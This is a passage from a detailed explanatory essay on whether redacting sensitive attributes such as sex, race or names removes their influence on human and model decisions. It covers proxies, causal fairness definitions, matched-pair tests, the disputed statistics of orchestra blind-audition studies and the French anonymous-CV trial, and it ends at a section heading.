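# Whether removing sensitive information from inputs removes its influence on decisions and learned models

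## What redaction is and how to tell whether it worked

Redaction means removing or masking information before it reaches the person or system making a decision. Some employers strip names from job applications, many journals withhold authors' names from referees, some orchestras audition candidates behind a screen, and lenders leave race and sex out of the data used in their credit models. The hidden information is a sensitive attribute, a fact whose influence on the decision is unwanted. Sex, ethnicity and age are the usual examples, but a paper's authorship can also be one, as can the opinion of a person who asks a chatbot to judge a dispute.

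One reason to redact information is that people are bad at disregarding what they know. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, cite research on hindsight bias, in which people fail to estimate what they would have thought without some piece of information. They fail even when experimenters tell them to overcome the bias, and even when they have an incentive to act ignorant. Withholding the information from decision-makers therefore looks much safer than asking them to ignore it.

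The inputs left after redaction can still reveal what was removed. Suppose an employer blacks out the name on a job application but leaves in "captain of the women's rowing club." That line is a proxy, a remaining input that is statistically associated with the sensitive attribute. Most proxies are less obvious. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on statistical decision rules, gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States correlated slightly with being female. One visit reveals almost nothing, but a browsing history with many such weak signals supports a fairly accurate guess. When the remaining inputs together still allow someone to predict the removed attribute, the data contain a redundant encoding of it.

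Amazon had a problem similar to the rowing-club one. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that the company had built 500 models to score job applicants and trained them on ten years of past résumés, mostly from men. The system marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers neutralised those particular terms, but Dastin's anonymous sources said this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't find other ways to sort candidates. One source said the models favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

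Fairness through unawareness is the policy of leaving the sensitive attribute out of a model's inputs and doing nothing else. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, called it "fairness through blindness" and listed redundant encoding as a successful attack on it. According to Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lenders typically also review their other variables and drop the ones they identify as proxies, which makes the model's predictions worse. (Sharma works for the lender Upstart and proposes a way to keep such variables in altered form.) The predictions get worse because a proxy usually also carries other useful information. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) gives the example of a loan applicant whose employment history lists "nurse". The word suggests that the applicant is a woman, but a bank also needs to know the applicant's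 occupation.

### Recovered, used, or better?

People who ask whether a redaction worked may be asking whether anyone can still recover the redacted attribute, whether it still affects the decision, or whether the decisions have improved. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) found a similar split among published definitions of proxy discrimination. Some depend on whether the proxy can be used to recreate the attribute, some on whether the model uses the proxy, and some on whether the final decisions are associated with the attribute. People regularly offer a good answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

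Recoverability is how accurately one can predict the removed attribute from what is left. Average accuracy can be low even when the attribute is certain for some people. In a pool of 500 women and 500 men, for example, 25 women and no men might list the women's rowing club. Someone who guesses each applicant's sex from that line alone will be right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, but will be certain about those 25 women. Sharma therefore measures a variable by its most revealing value rather than its average association with the group.

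The size of the group matters too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person belongs to a group, given some value of a variable, equal the odds before knowing that value multiplied by how many times likelier the value is among members than among non-members. Suppose a rule flags a variable only when one of its values makes membership at least 95% probable. That value must be at least 19 times likelier among members if the group is half the population, but about 614 times likelier if the group is 3% of it, so the rule would miss many proxies for small minorities. Context also matters. Tschantz notes that the language a family speaks at home reveals much more about whether they are immigrants once one knows which country the home is in.

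Being able to infer an attribute is different from using it. A judge uses the attribute if the decision changes when the attribute, or the traces of it, change. A recruiter may read the rowing-club line, realise that the applicant is a woman, and give the fact no weight. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) make this point about photographs of faces in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. A modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from the photographs, but not every face-recognition system built on them necessarily exploits that to anyone's disadvantage. If nothing left in the file carried any information about sex, sex could not sway the decision, but if some information remains, the judge may or may not use it.

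The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) draws a related line between omitting a variable and being immune to it. Sometimes omission is enough. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, work out when, for proxies such as a name. They say that a predictor R is free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P,

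P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

The "do" means that someone sets the proxy to that value, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. Assigning people different names would then leave the distribution of predictions unchanged. Leaving the proxy out of the inputs achieves this if the proxy has no causal path to any of the remaining features. Blacking out a name is therefore enough when the name never affected anything else in the file. It may not be enough if earlier employers rejected the applicant because of the name, since the name would still influence the decision through the shorter work history. The guarantee also covers only the name, so the applicant's sex can still affect the decision through the rowing club.

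Whether the decisions are *better* depends on a standard, and someone has to state it. Three are common:

- **Equal treatment of matched cases.** Dwork and colleagues require that people who are similar for the task at hand get similar decisions. Formally, D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y): the gap between the chances that two people x and y face may not exceed the distance between the people themselves. The hard part is d, because somebody must decide who counts as similar to whom.
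- **Equal outcomes between groups.** The acceptance rate is the same in each group, whatever the applicants are like. Writers on the subject call this statistical or demographic parity. A variant equalises error rates instead.
- **Accuracy.** This is the share of predictions that match what actually happens, for instance whether a borrower repays.

A decision process can meet one of these standards and fail another. The University of California at Berkeley once admitted a lower share of its female applicants than of its male ones, and so failed on equal outcomes. Kilbertus and colleagues recount that women had applied to more competitive departments, and that after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Equal rates can also mislead. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully in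 one and carelessly in the other, so that the second group builds up a poor record. In work on hiring algorithms, *The Illusion of Fairness* (2025) found that a common intervention, equalising the groups' base rates, appeared to achieve parity on traditional measures, but data from controlled experiments showed a remaining disparity of roughly 10%.

Public arguments about redaction often confuse whether a decision used sensitive information with whether its outcomes differ between groups. When married couples noticed that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) cites the exchange as an example of fairness through unawareness. The couples were complaining about outcomes, so the bank's reply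 could have been entirely true without answering their complaint.

### Fixed judges and learners

A fixed judge is a person or trained model whose way of judging has already formed when the information is removed. If someone blacks out the name on a job application, an experienced recruiter or an already trained model will apply the same way of judging to less information.

A learner is a model that engineers fit to past outcomes after removing the sensitive information. Roughly, they supply many old files, each with its result (hired or not hired), and an algorithm searches for the rule whose predictions best match those results. Suppose that past recruiters favoured men. Removing the names from the old files leaves that preference in the results. A rule that subtracts points for the women's rowing club may then match the results better than a rule that ignores the club, in which case the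 algorithm will favour it even if nobody intended that.

A judge whose habits formed before the redaction is under no such pressure. If a recruiter's prejudice was triggered by applicants' names, removing the names might prevent it from affecting decisions. But the recruiter may already react to other details, such as membership in a rowing club, or may start to guess what was removed. The same redaction could therefore have quite different effects depending on whether the judge's habits formed before or after it, and the size of that difference should be measured.

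The line between a fixed judge and a learner is a little blurry. A recruiter who spends years on anonymised files and hears how each hire turned out gradually becomes a learner. A language model is a fixed judge when it reads résumés, but its developers trained it on a huge amount of text in which names, sexes and occupations appear together. Anthis and colleagues note that such models can readily infer an author's age, location and gender from writing.

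### Where the removal happens

Sensitive information can be removed from the input at decision time, such as the name on a form, the identity of a musician auditioning behind a screen, or the sentence in a prompt where users give their own view. For a human judge, this is the only practical option. With a model, engineers can also change the training data by deleting a column from a table or whole documents from a collection of text. Fairness through unawareness usually does both, because a column left out of training is also left out of the model's inputs.

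National origin is harder to redact from a sentence than from a table, where it can have its own column to drop. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the grammar, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

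The last place to remove information is the model's internal representation, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* describes one method, adversarial training, in which a classifier learns its task while a second model, the adversary, is trained to predict the protected attribute from the classifier's internal features. Training pushes the classifier towards features on which the adversary fails. However, combinations of other attributes can still stand in for the missing one.

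### The matched-pair test

The basic test of whether a decision uses a sensitive attribute is to give the same kind of judge two cases that differ only in that attribute and compare the decisions. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a well-known version by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman, who sent 38 testers in pairs to about 150 car dealerships to bargain for the same model of car. The testers in each pair differed in race or gender, but they followed a script, wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran a similar test with fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks.

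With a model the test is easier and much cleaner, because a researcher can submit the same case twice and the model won't remember the first reading. Christian and Mazor wrote 65 scenarios that call for a yes or a no, such as whether to approve a loan, and filled each one with every combination of two genders and four races, for 520 prompts. They added 65 versions that mention neither gender nor race, and the same model's decisions on these are the blinded baseline. Comparing decisions with this baseline can reveal effects that a swap would miss. For example, if any mention of gender made a model more lenient towards men and women equally, swapping "man" for "woman" would not reveal the effect.

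Changing *only* the attribute is difficult. A name may signal social class as well as race, and some employers may not notice the name. Ayres and Siegelman did not try to even out their testers' accents, which one can defend by arguing that accent is part of what race means in practice. Holding everything else constant also has a drawback. Bertrand and Mullainathan's paired résumés had the same neighbourhoods, so, as *Testing discrimination in practice* points out, the design probably understates how much irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks in real life.

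Swapping one name for another cannot test a redaction that removes names, because the judge receives the same input either way and every such procedure passes. A useful test has to change the traces that remain in the text, for example by replacing "women's rowing club" with "men's rowing club" and leaving the rest alone, and then check whether the decision changes.

The alternative is to compare whole procedures on real cases. A journal editor could randomly assign incoming papers to referees who know the authors' names or referees who do not, and compare how each group of authors fares. This needs no fictitious papers, and it measures the effect of redaction on outcomes even if some referees guess who wrote the papers. For a model, the experimenter must also decide whether to retrain. Tschantz points out that rerunning the same trained model without a proxy shows how that model depends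 on the proxy, while finding out how the learning algorithm uses the proxy requires retraining without it.

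## Orchestra auditions behind a screen

When an orchestra auditions musicians behind a screen, the jury hears them but can't see them. The jury is a fixed judge, because its members learned what good playing sounds like long before the screen went up, and the screen removes nearly everything except the playing. Redaction should therefore work here if it works anywhere. People who favour redaction in other fields often cite orchestras as proof that it works, and most of them rely on *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), an article by the economists Goldin and Rouse.

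Until about 1970, the music director of a leading American orchestra largely chose its players personally, mostly from the male students of a few teachers. Some directors had a low opinion of women as musicians. Goldin and Rouse quote a remark attributed to Zubin Mehta, who conducted the New York Philharmonic from 1978 to 1990: "I just don't think women should be in an orchestra." During the 1970s and 1980s, most major orchestras began to advertise their openings widely and gave their musicians a say in hiring. Many also began to hold auditions behind a screen, as the Boston Symphony Orchestra had done since 1952.

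Women made up about 10% of newly hired players before 1970 and about 35% by the 1990s. The screen is only one possible cause of the increase. Over the same decades, more women entered the professions, more women auditioned, and conductors may have become more willing to hire them.

### How much the screen hides

Each candidate in a blind round gets a number, and the jurors write their ratings next to it. Only the personnel manager knows which number belongs to whom. The screen is a large, heavy cloth that lets sound through, or something like a big room divider. Some orchestras also roll out a carpet so that the jury can't tell a woman's footsteps from a man's. Goldin and Rouse note that without a carpet, the personnel manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and then make the footsteps himself. *Eyes Wide Shut*, a musician's essay published by New Music USA, mentions rules against speaking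 and wearing perfume, and warns that a cough can reveal a candidate's sex.

The playing could also be a proxy, if men and women play differently or if jurors recognise a particular musician's style. Goldin and Rouse think this rarely matters. Candidates play short excerpts that the orchestra chose in advance, usually for 5 to 10 minutes, which leaves little room for individuality. Jury membership changes between auditions, so jurors don't get used to the regular applicants, and a juror who does identify someone has only one vote. The musicians and personnel managers they interviewed all said that jurors can't identify the vast majority of candidates and that those who try are usually wrong.

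That is testimony from insiders, not a measurement. It also concerns players' identity, while the sensitive attribute in the study is sex. A juror who mistakes one female violinist for another still gets her sex right, and someone guessing sex at random would be right about half the time. To measure how well jurors can tell sex from the playing, an orchestra could ask them to write down a guess for each candidate number and compare the guesses with the names. Goldin and Rouse report no such test.

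Candidates' identities leak much more through the many stages of hiring that have no screen at all. A live audition usually has a preliminary round, sometimes a semifinal, and a final. In the records that Goldin and Rouse collected, 84% of preliminary rounds and 78% of semifinals were blind, but only 17% of finals, which the music director nearly always attends. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, point out two further stages at which the orchestra knows who the candidates are. Many orchestras screen résumés and recordings before the preliminary round, and after the final they may have the winner play with the orchestra for a trial period. At the Metropolitan Opera in New York, 208 people sent résumés for one orchestra audition in 2014 and 67 played in the preliminary round, so about two-thirds of the applicants had dropped out before a screen could protect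 them.

### Comparing musicians with themselves

The economists Goldin and Rouse obtained confidential audition records from eight major American orchestras, dating from the late 1950s to 1995. The records listed everyone who played and marked those who advanced. After exclusions, such as rounds with no women, the sample contained 7,065 people in 588 rounds. Counting each musician once per round played gives 14,121 person-rounds. Goldin and Rouse worked out each musician's sex mainly from the first name.

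No orchestra assigned candidates to the screen at random, so the economists used a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their equation is

P = α + βF + γB + δ(F × B) + controls + error.

P is the chance that a musician advances. F is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and B is 1 if the round is blind and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient γ is the change in a man's chance when the jury uses a screen. A woman's chance changes by γ + δ, so δ is the additional effect of the screen on women. If blind rounds were equally easier or harder for everybody, that would change γ but not δ.

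In the preliminary rounds, for example, among musicians whom juries heard both with and without a screen, 28.6% of women advanced from blind rounds and 19.3% from open ones, a gain of 9.3 percentage points with the screen. For men, the figures were 20.2% and 22.5%, a loss of 2.3 points. The change with the screen was therefore 11.6 points more favourable to women than to men.

If the women who play in blind rounds are weaker musicians than the women who play in open ones, δ will reflect that difference in ability as well as the effect of the screen. Goldin and Rouse dealt with this by adding individual fixed effects, which give each musician a separate baseline. The analysis then compares each musician's results behind a screen with their own results in full view, so any ability that stays constant over the years cancels out.

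Most of the data don't help this method estimate the screen's effect, because a musician who only played behind a screen has no open audition for comparison. Musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen account for 639 of 5,395 person-rounds in preliminaries not followed by a semifinal, 223 of 1,360 in semifinals, and 67 of 1,127 in finals. The sample used to measure the screen's effect is therefore much smaller than the well-known total of 14,121.

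Most of the variation in the use of screens was also between orchestras, about 73% of it in preliminary rounds and 71% in finals. The typical comparison was of a musician who played for one orchestra with a screen and for a different orchestra without one. If orchestras with screens were also fairer to women in other ways, the screen would get credit for that. As a check, Goldin and Rouse looked at three orchestras that had changed their policy and compared auditions before and after the change at the same orchestra. They had to pool all the rounds to do it. Women gained 4.1 points relative to men, with a standard error of 3.9. (A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray by chance. A range of about two standard errors on either side gives the usual 95% interval, which here runs from roughly −4 to +12 points.)

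### Why the raw figures point the other way

Without fixed effects, the result reverses. At every stage, women in the full sample did worse relative to men in blind rounds than in open ones. The table gives the percentage-point change in women's success relative to men's when the jury used a screen, calculated from the figures in Goldin and Rouse.

| Stage | All musicians | Musicians heard both ways | With fixed effects and controls (standard error) |
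|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | −6.0 | +11.6 | +11.1 (6.7) |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | −16.8 | −1.6 | −2.5 (25.1) |
| Semifinal | −13.0 | −25.6 | −23.5 (13.3) |
| Final | −4.4 | +28.1 | +33.1 (18.1) |
| Hired, over the whole audition | −2.8 | +1.1 | +0.6 (1.3) |

Goldin and Rouse's explanation is that the screen changed who applied. Suppose ten strong female players each have a 30% chance of advancing when the jury can see them. A screen raises their chances to 40% but also encourages ten weaker female players to apply, each with a 10% chance. The average for women falls from 30% to 25%, even though the screen helped all of the original ten.

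This can account for the figures only if the screen drew in weaker women to a greater extent than weaker men. There is some indirect support for this. Blind preliminary rounds averaged 40 candidates and open ones 26, and where no semifinal followed, women were 37% of the candidates in blind rounds and 33% in open ones. But screens became common in the same years that orchestras began to advertise more widely, so the screen may not have caused the larger turnout. Goldin and Rouse doubt that many women held out for blind auditions, because openings were too rare for anyone to be choosy. Most of the extra women would therefore have to be people who otherwise wouldn't have auditioned at all. In a footnote, Goldin and Rouse call a changed pool the obvious explanation but say they were "unable to show this empirically."

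Differences between years or orchestras don't explain the raw pattern either. When Goldin and Rouse controlled for year, instrument and orchestra but not for the individual musician, women still lost 6.7 points relative to men in preliminary rounds with no semifinal (standard error 2.8). That estimate is more standard errors from zero than any in the last column of the table.

If fixed effects are the right correction, this negative result reflects only who applied. The fixed-effects estimates are probably the better guide, since comparing the same person across auditions removes a large and plausible source of error. They don't rule out that women who moved from open to blind auditions were improving faster than men who did the same. Goldin and Rouse adjusted for the number of earlier auditions and the years since the last one, and the estimates hardly changed.

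### The 50% and the "severalfold" increase

Goldin and Rouse write in their conclusion that the screen makes a woman 50% more likely to advance from certain preliminary rounds and increases "by severalfold" the likelihood that she will win the final. These two figures made the article famous. Goldin and Rouse don't show how they arrived at them, but the rates for musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen fit both figures well.

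The "certain" preliminary rounds are those with no semifinal to follow. Women's rate of advancing from these rounds rose from 19.3% to 28.6%, an increase of about 50%. The two rates come from 93 and 112 performances and have standard errors of 4.1 and 4.3 points. If the performances are treated as independent, the gain of 9.3 points has a standard error of about 5.9 points and a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +21 points. A rise of 50% is near the middle of that range, but so are rises of 30% and 70%, and the range also includes a slight fall.

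The figure for finals comes from far fewer people. Women won 23.5% of the time behind a screen (4 of 17 performances) and 8.7% without one (2 of 23), or 2.7 times as often with the screen. If the six wins had been distributed at random among the forty performances, four or more would have been behind the screen about one time in five. One fewer win in a blind final and one more in an open final would have made the rates 18% and 13%. The estimate with fixed effects and controls is larger, at 33 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +69.

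Goldin and Rouse describe the effects in these preliminary rounds and in the finals as statistically significant. With the full set of controls, they are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The semifinal estimate, which is unfavourable to women, is also significant at that level. The three estimates are 1.7, 1.8 and 1.8 standard errors from zero, so there is no statistical reason to accept the two favourable ones and dismiss the third.

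The semifinal result held up across periods, instruments, positions and orchestras. To explain it, Goldin and Rouse suggest that some committees practised a form of affirmative action. By the semifinal a jury has usually heard each candidate once already that day, and if it wants more women in the final, it may now feel confident enough to advance them. It can do that only if it can see which candidates are women. On this account the screen blocked prejudice in one round and favouritism in another, because it hides a candidate's sex whether the jury would have favoured or penalised her for it. Goldin and Rouse have no data on the jurors' motives, so their explanation remains a guess.

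### From advancing to being hired

To see whether the screen helped women get hired, Goldin and Rouse compared auditions in which every round was blind with all other auditions, again using fixed effects. With the full controls, women's chance of being hired rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to men's, with a standard error of 1.3.

The chance of winning any one of these auditions is below 3%, so even a one-point increase would be a large improvement. The 95% interval for the screen's estimated effect runs from about −2 to +3 percentage points, a range wide enough to include both eliminating a typical woman's chance and more than doubling it. The estimate therefore provides almost no evidence about the size or direction of the screen's effect on hiring.

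The economists also used the lists of players printed in concert programmes, which covered eleven orchestras and 1,128 musicians newly hired between 1970 and 1996. Allowing for each orchestra's own trend over time, they estimated that a new hire was 7.5 percentage points more likely to be a woman once the orchestra had adopted a screen. About 30% of all new hires in the period were women, so this would be an increase of a quarter. However, the underlying coefficient was 0.238 with a standard error of 0.183, which puts the 95% interval at very roughly −4 to +19 points.

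The claim that blind auditions explain about 30% of the rise in women among new hires comes from this estimate, since 7.5 points is 30% of the 25-point rise in women's share, from 10% to 35%. A separate calculation from the audition records gives about a third. It assumes 30 candidates per audition and a rise in the share of female candidates from 20% to 30%. On those assumptions, the average woman's chance of winning must have risen by 2.2 points, and the calculation attributes one of those points to the screen. That one point is a rounded estimate from the hiring analysis (1.1 points before the controls, with a standard error of 1.3). The two results are close, but each relies on an estimate with more error than their agreement suggests.

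Summaries of the work have not always included this caution. Goldin and Rouse opened the abstract of their 1997 working paper with the 50% and the severalfold increase. By 2000 they had moved those figures to the conclusion and used the abstract to warn of large standard errors and "one persistent effect in the opposite direction." A later Harvard Kennedy School summary lists the gains in preliminary rounds and finals without standard errors, and states that blind auditions "significantly reduced" gender-biased hiring.

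### The dispute of 2019

In a blog post called *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, a scientist named Pallesen pointed out that the study's raw figures favour men behind the screen, that the samples of musicians heard both with and without a screen are tiny, and that the regressions test many things at once. Only one p-value in the main table, 0.042, was below the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) Since the table contained at least eight tests, Pallesen applied a standard correction by multiplying that p-value by eight, and got about 0.33. He concluded that the study contains no statistically significant evidence that blind auditions help women.

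The fixed effects provide a reasonable answer to his point about the raw figures, though that answer has the weakness already described. He used the wrong p-value, but the correct one wouldn't have hurt his case. The 0.042 comes from a test of whether women did better in blind finals than in open ones, without comparing them with men. The p-value for the comparison with men is about 0.07 before any correction.

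Even so, his conclusion is slightly too strong. In one check, Goldin and Rouse replaced their own judgement of each musician's sex with census data on how often each first name belongs to a woman. The gain in preliminary rounds was then 13.9 points with a standard error of 6.6, and the loss in semifinals was 24.2 points with a standard error of 12.0. Both results are just significant at the 5% level.

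Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, took up the criticism on his blog in May 2019. Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra* quotes his main objection, that nobody should be "making a big deal about point estimates" with such large standard errors. He also couldn't work out where the 50% came from. Goldin explained the figure in an interview for Faye Flam's Japan Times column, *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019). She said the number comes from isolating the people who played in both kinds of audition and applies only to certain stages. Her explanation matches the calculation from 19.3% and 28.6%, but it doesn't address Gelman's objection about the standard errors.

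Gelman was especially critical of the economists' remark that nearly all their estimates were "economically significant." He replied that this "doesn't mean anything at all," as The College Fix's *New research pokes holes in famous study on gender bias* reports. Economists normally use the phrase for an effect that would matter if it were real, and a 50% increase would. But a small, noisy study tends to produce big estimates whether or not the true effect is big. With a standard error of 6.7 points, an estimate has to exceed about 13 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so if the true gain were 10 points, every estimate that met this threshold would exaggerate it.

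The study also doesn't show that the screen had no effect. If the screen gave women 10 points in preliminary rounds, a study with this standard error would detect the effect at the 5% level only about one time in three, so a nonsignificant result is likely even if the screen works well. Flam argues in The Japan Times that data too noisy to establish that blind auditions increased the hiring of women don't prove that there was no effect or no discrimination.

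Christina Hoff Sommers of the American Enterprise Institute brought the criticism to a wider audience in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019), she argued that the key analysis used candidates from only three of the eight orchestras, and that screens seemed to help women in preliminary rounds but men in semifinals. She is right about the semifinals but only partly right about the number of orchestras. The musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen include candidates from all eight, but Goldin and Rouse say in a note that at most three orchestras supplied the completely blind auditions in the comparison of hiring rates, and that only one supplied the preliminary-round auditions without a screen. The 50% figure may therefore largely reflect how one orchestra treated women when it could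 see them.

Sommers also cited an Australian trial of anonymised job applications, in which managers shortlisted fewer women when applicants' sex was hidden. The trial is weak evidence about American orchestras in the 1970s, because the Australian managers worked decades later and, she said, many of them already favoured women. It gives some support to the economists' guess about semifinals, because it suggests that hiding sex can remove an advantage.

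Goldin and Rouse gave the best defence of their article in advance, when they argued that the weight of the evidence matters more than any single coefficient. Several estimates do suggest that screens helped women, but they aren't independent, because many come from the same eight orchestras and overlapping groups of musicians. The semifinal estimate is also just as strong in the opposite direction. Overall, the evidence modestly favours a benefit to women in the preliminary rounds, but it doesn't settle whether screens helped women get hired, which is what most people cite the article for.

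### French juries and the sex of an instrument

Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024) collected newer records for *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*. They suspected that juries might prefer whichever sex usually plays the instrument, rather than being biased for or against women in general. In French orchestras, the share of women ranges from 1% to 85% depending on the instrument. Most trombonists, tuba players and horn players are men, while women are well represented among flautists and violinists.

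The team gathered records of 12,521 performances from 322 competitions held by 13 French orchestras between 2001 and 2021. They excluded first rounds, in which juries quickly reject many candidates well below the standard. They also excluded any round that followed one without a screen, because bias in the earlier round might already have changed who was left. They then picked one performance at random for each musician, which left 1,339 performances.

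Their method adds a third comparison to the two in the American study. It measures how the gap between women and men changes when auditions use a screen, and how that change depends on the share of women who play the instrument. The coefficient for this triple interaction was 3.60 (standard error 1.38), significant at the 1% level.

The size of the effect is easier to see in odds, the chance of passing a round divided by the chance of failing it. On an instrument where 10% of players are women, the published coefficients imply that a woman's odds of passing were about 1.5 times a man's behind a screen, but about half a man's when the jury could see her. Where 75% of players are women, a woman's odds were about half a man's behind a screen and about twice a man's without one. These ratios are rough because some of the coefficients are imprecise. On instruments with a fairly even mix, neither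 sex had much of an advantage with or without a screen.

Parodi and colleagues explain the results behind the screen by a "survivor effect." A girl who takes up the trombone faces discouragement that a boy doesn't, so weaker female trombonists are more likely to give up, and those who reach an audition are better on average than the men. On this reading, the women do better than the men behind a screen but worse in an open audition, despite their advantage in skill. The same explanation applies to men who play the harp or flute.

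If this is right, a screen shouldn't be judged by whether it produces equal outcomes. Women should pass more often than men on the trombone, because the women who audition are better. Pooling all the instruments would also hide most of the screen's effect, since a screen that helps female trombonists and male flautists could leave women's overall pass rate almost unchanged. That might partly explain why the American estimates, which average over instruments, are so unstable, though small samples would make them unstable anyway.

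The French study has only one performance per musician, so unlike the American study, it can't compare the same person's results in blind and open rounds. Its comparison is valid only if the candidates in the two kinds of round are alike in ability. In support of this assumption, Parodi and colleagues argue that permanent jobs are so scarce that musicians enter every competition they can, with or without a screen, and that an orchestra applies its policy to all instruments alike. They also assume that jurors can't tell a candidate's sex through the screen and that their decisions in blind rounds reflect the true quality of the playing. If jurors could sometimes tell, the blind rounds would contain some bias too, and the comparison would probably understate the bias in open rounds.

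### Hiring by race

A screen hides a musician's race as well as sex, and some musicians wanted it for that reason. In 1968 the African-American cellist Earl Madison brought a civil suit against the New York Philharmonic, alleging that its auditions were discriminatory because they weren't screened. Goldin and Rouse report that the ruling cleared the orchestra of discrimination in hiring permanent players but found that it had discriminated in hiring substitutes.

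Fang and O'Flaherty studied how screens affected the hiring of Asian musicians. They couldn't get the confidential audition records, so they used lists of orchestra members, identified Asian players by surname, and asked eight orchestras or their archives when each had first used a screen. Their data run from 1931 to 1995. After controlling for year and orchestra, they estimate that an orchestra hired about four times as many Asian musicians when it used a screen, with a 95% interval of roughly two to seven times. The increase was small in absolute terms. Asian players' share of the membership rose by a little over half a percentage point, or about half a person in an orchestra of 100.

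These estimates are much further from zero than those for women, but they're less reliable than they look. An orchestra's membership barely changes from one year to the next, so 463 yearly observations of eight orchestras contain much less information than 463 independent observations would, and the standard errors don't appear to account for this. The number of Asian musicians trained in Western classical music was also growing. The controls for each year would account for this growth only if it affected all the orchestras equally, rather than reaching some of them sooner.

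A more basic problem is that Fang and O'Flaherty have no data on applicants. Four times as many hires could mean that juries became fairer to Asian candidates, that more Asian candidates auditioned, or both. They accept this but argue that extra applicants would still be evidence about discrimination, because musicians pay their own way to auditions and one who expects unfair treatment may decide to save the money. They imagine an orchestra whose jury would treat women and Asians fairly, but which has a sign telling them not to apply. Taking down the sign would increase hiring without changing the jury, and a screen might work in a similar way, by convincing people that it's worth auditioning.

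That is a good argument for a benefit of redaction that has nothing to do with how judges use information, but it doesn't establish that the screen brought in more applicants. Fang and O'Flaherty credit Goldin and Rouse with establishing this for women, but Goldin and Rouse said they had been unable to show that the applicant pool changed.

There's less sign of a change for other groups. The League of American Orchestras' *Rethinking Blind Auditions* describes screens as successful in some respects, but adds that the percentage of Black, Indigenous and other musicians of colour has not risen significantly over the years. This could happen even if juries behind screens are unbiased, because a violinist who wins a place in a top orchestra has usually been playing since about the age of five, and a screen can't make up for a lack of lessons in childhood.

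## Job applications with the name removed

Anonymous job applications hide a candidate's identity from recruiters, much as a screen hides a musician from the jurors at an orchestra audition, and both recruiters and jurors are fixed judges. But the meaning of a line on a résumé can depend on who wrote it, which is hardly true of a violin excerpt, and the interview reveals the candidate's identity.

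The evidence is better than for orchestras, because several governments and city councils set up trials with comparison groups. The results seem to conflict at first. Hiding names helped minority applicants get interviews in a Dutch city and a Swedish one, but hurt their chances in France.

### The French trial

In March 2006, a few months after riots in the suburbs of Paris and other cities, France passed a law requiring firms with more than fifty employees to use anonymous résumés. The government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. Instead, the state employment agency, Pôle Emploi, began a voluntary scheme in 2009 in eight of the country's hundred or so departments. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2011) reported on the scheme in *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme*.

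J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, describes the trial's design in *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. Pôle Emploi invited firms to take part if they had more than fifty employees and had asked it to screen applicants, and 62% accepted. For each job, an agent picked a pool of candidates with the right skills. A random draw then assigned the job and its whole pool to ordinary or anonymous résumés. Because the agent chose the candidates before the draw, the two groups should have been alike on average. The anonymous résumés left out name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. The researchers followed 1,268 candidates for 598 jobs.

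Immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods all counted as minority candidates. With ordinary résumés, these candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview. With anonymous résumés, they were 13 points less likely, so anonymity widened the gap by 10.7 points. According to The Connexion's news report *Anonymous CVs don't work*, minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chance rose from one in eight to one in six. Since firms held about as many interviews per job as before, anonymity mostly shifted interviews from minority candidates to others.

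J-PAL's summary gives no standard errors, but the sample size allows a rough estimate of the minimum. With 1,268 candidates and those four interview rates, the standard error of the 10.7-point estimate can't be much below 3.4 points, even if the candidates are independent and split among the four groups in the most favourable way. The true figure is probably higher because candidates for the same job share a recruiter. At best, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 17 points, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is uncertain.

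Recruiters who saw ordinary résumés tended to prefer candidates of their own sex, and the same redaction helpfully reduced that preference. The two results are compatible because a name often reveals both sex and origin, and recruiters seem to have used sex to favour people like themselves and origin to help disadvantaged candidates.

### Why anonymity hurt minority candidates

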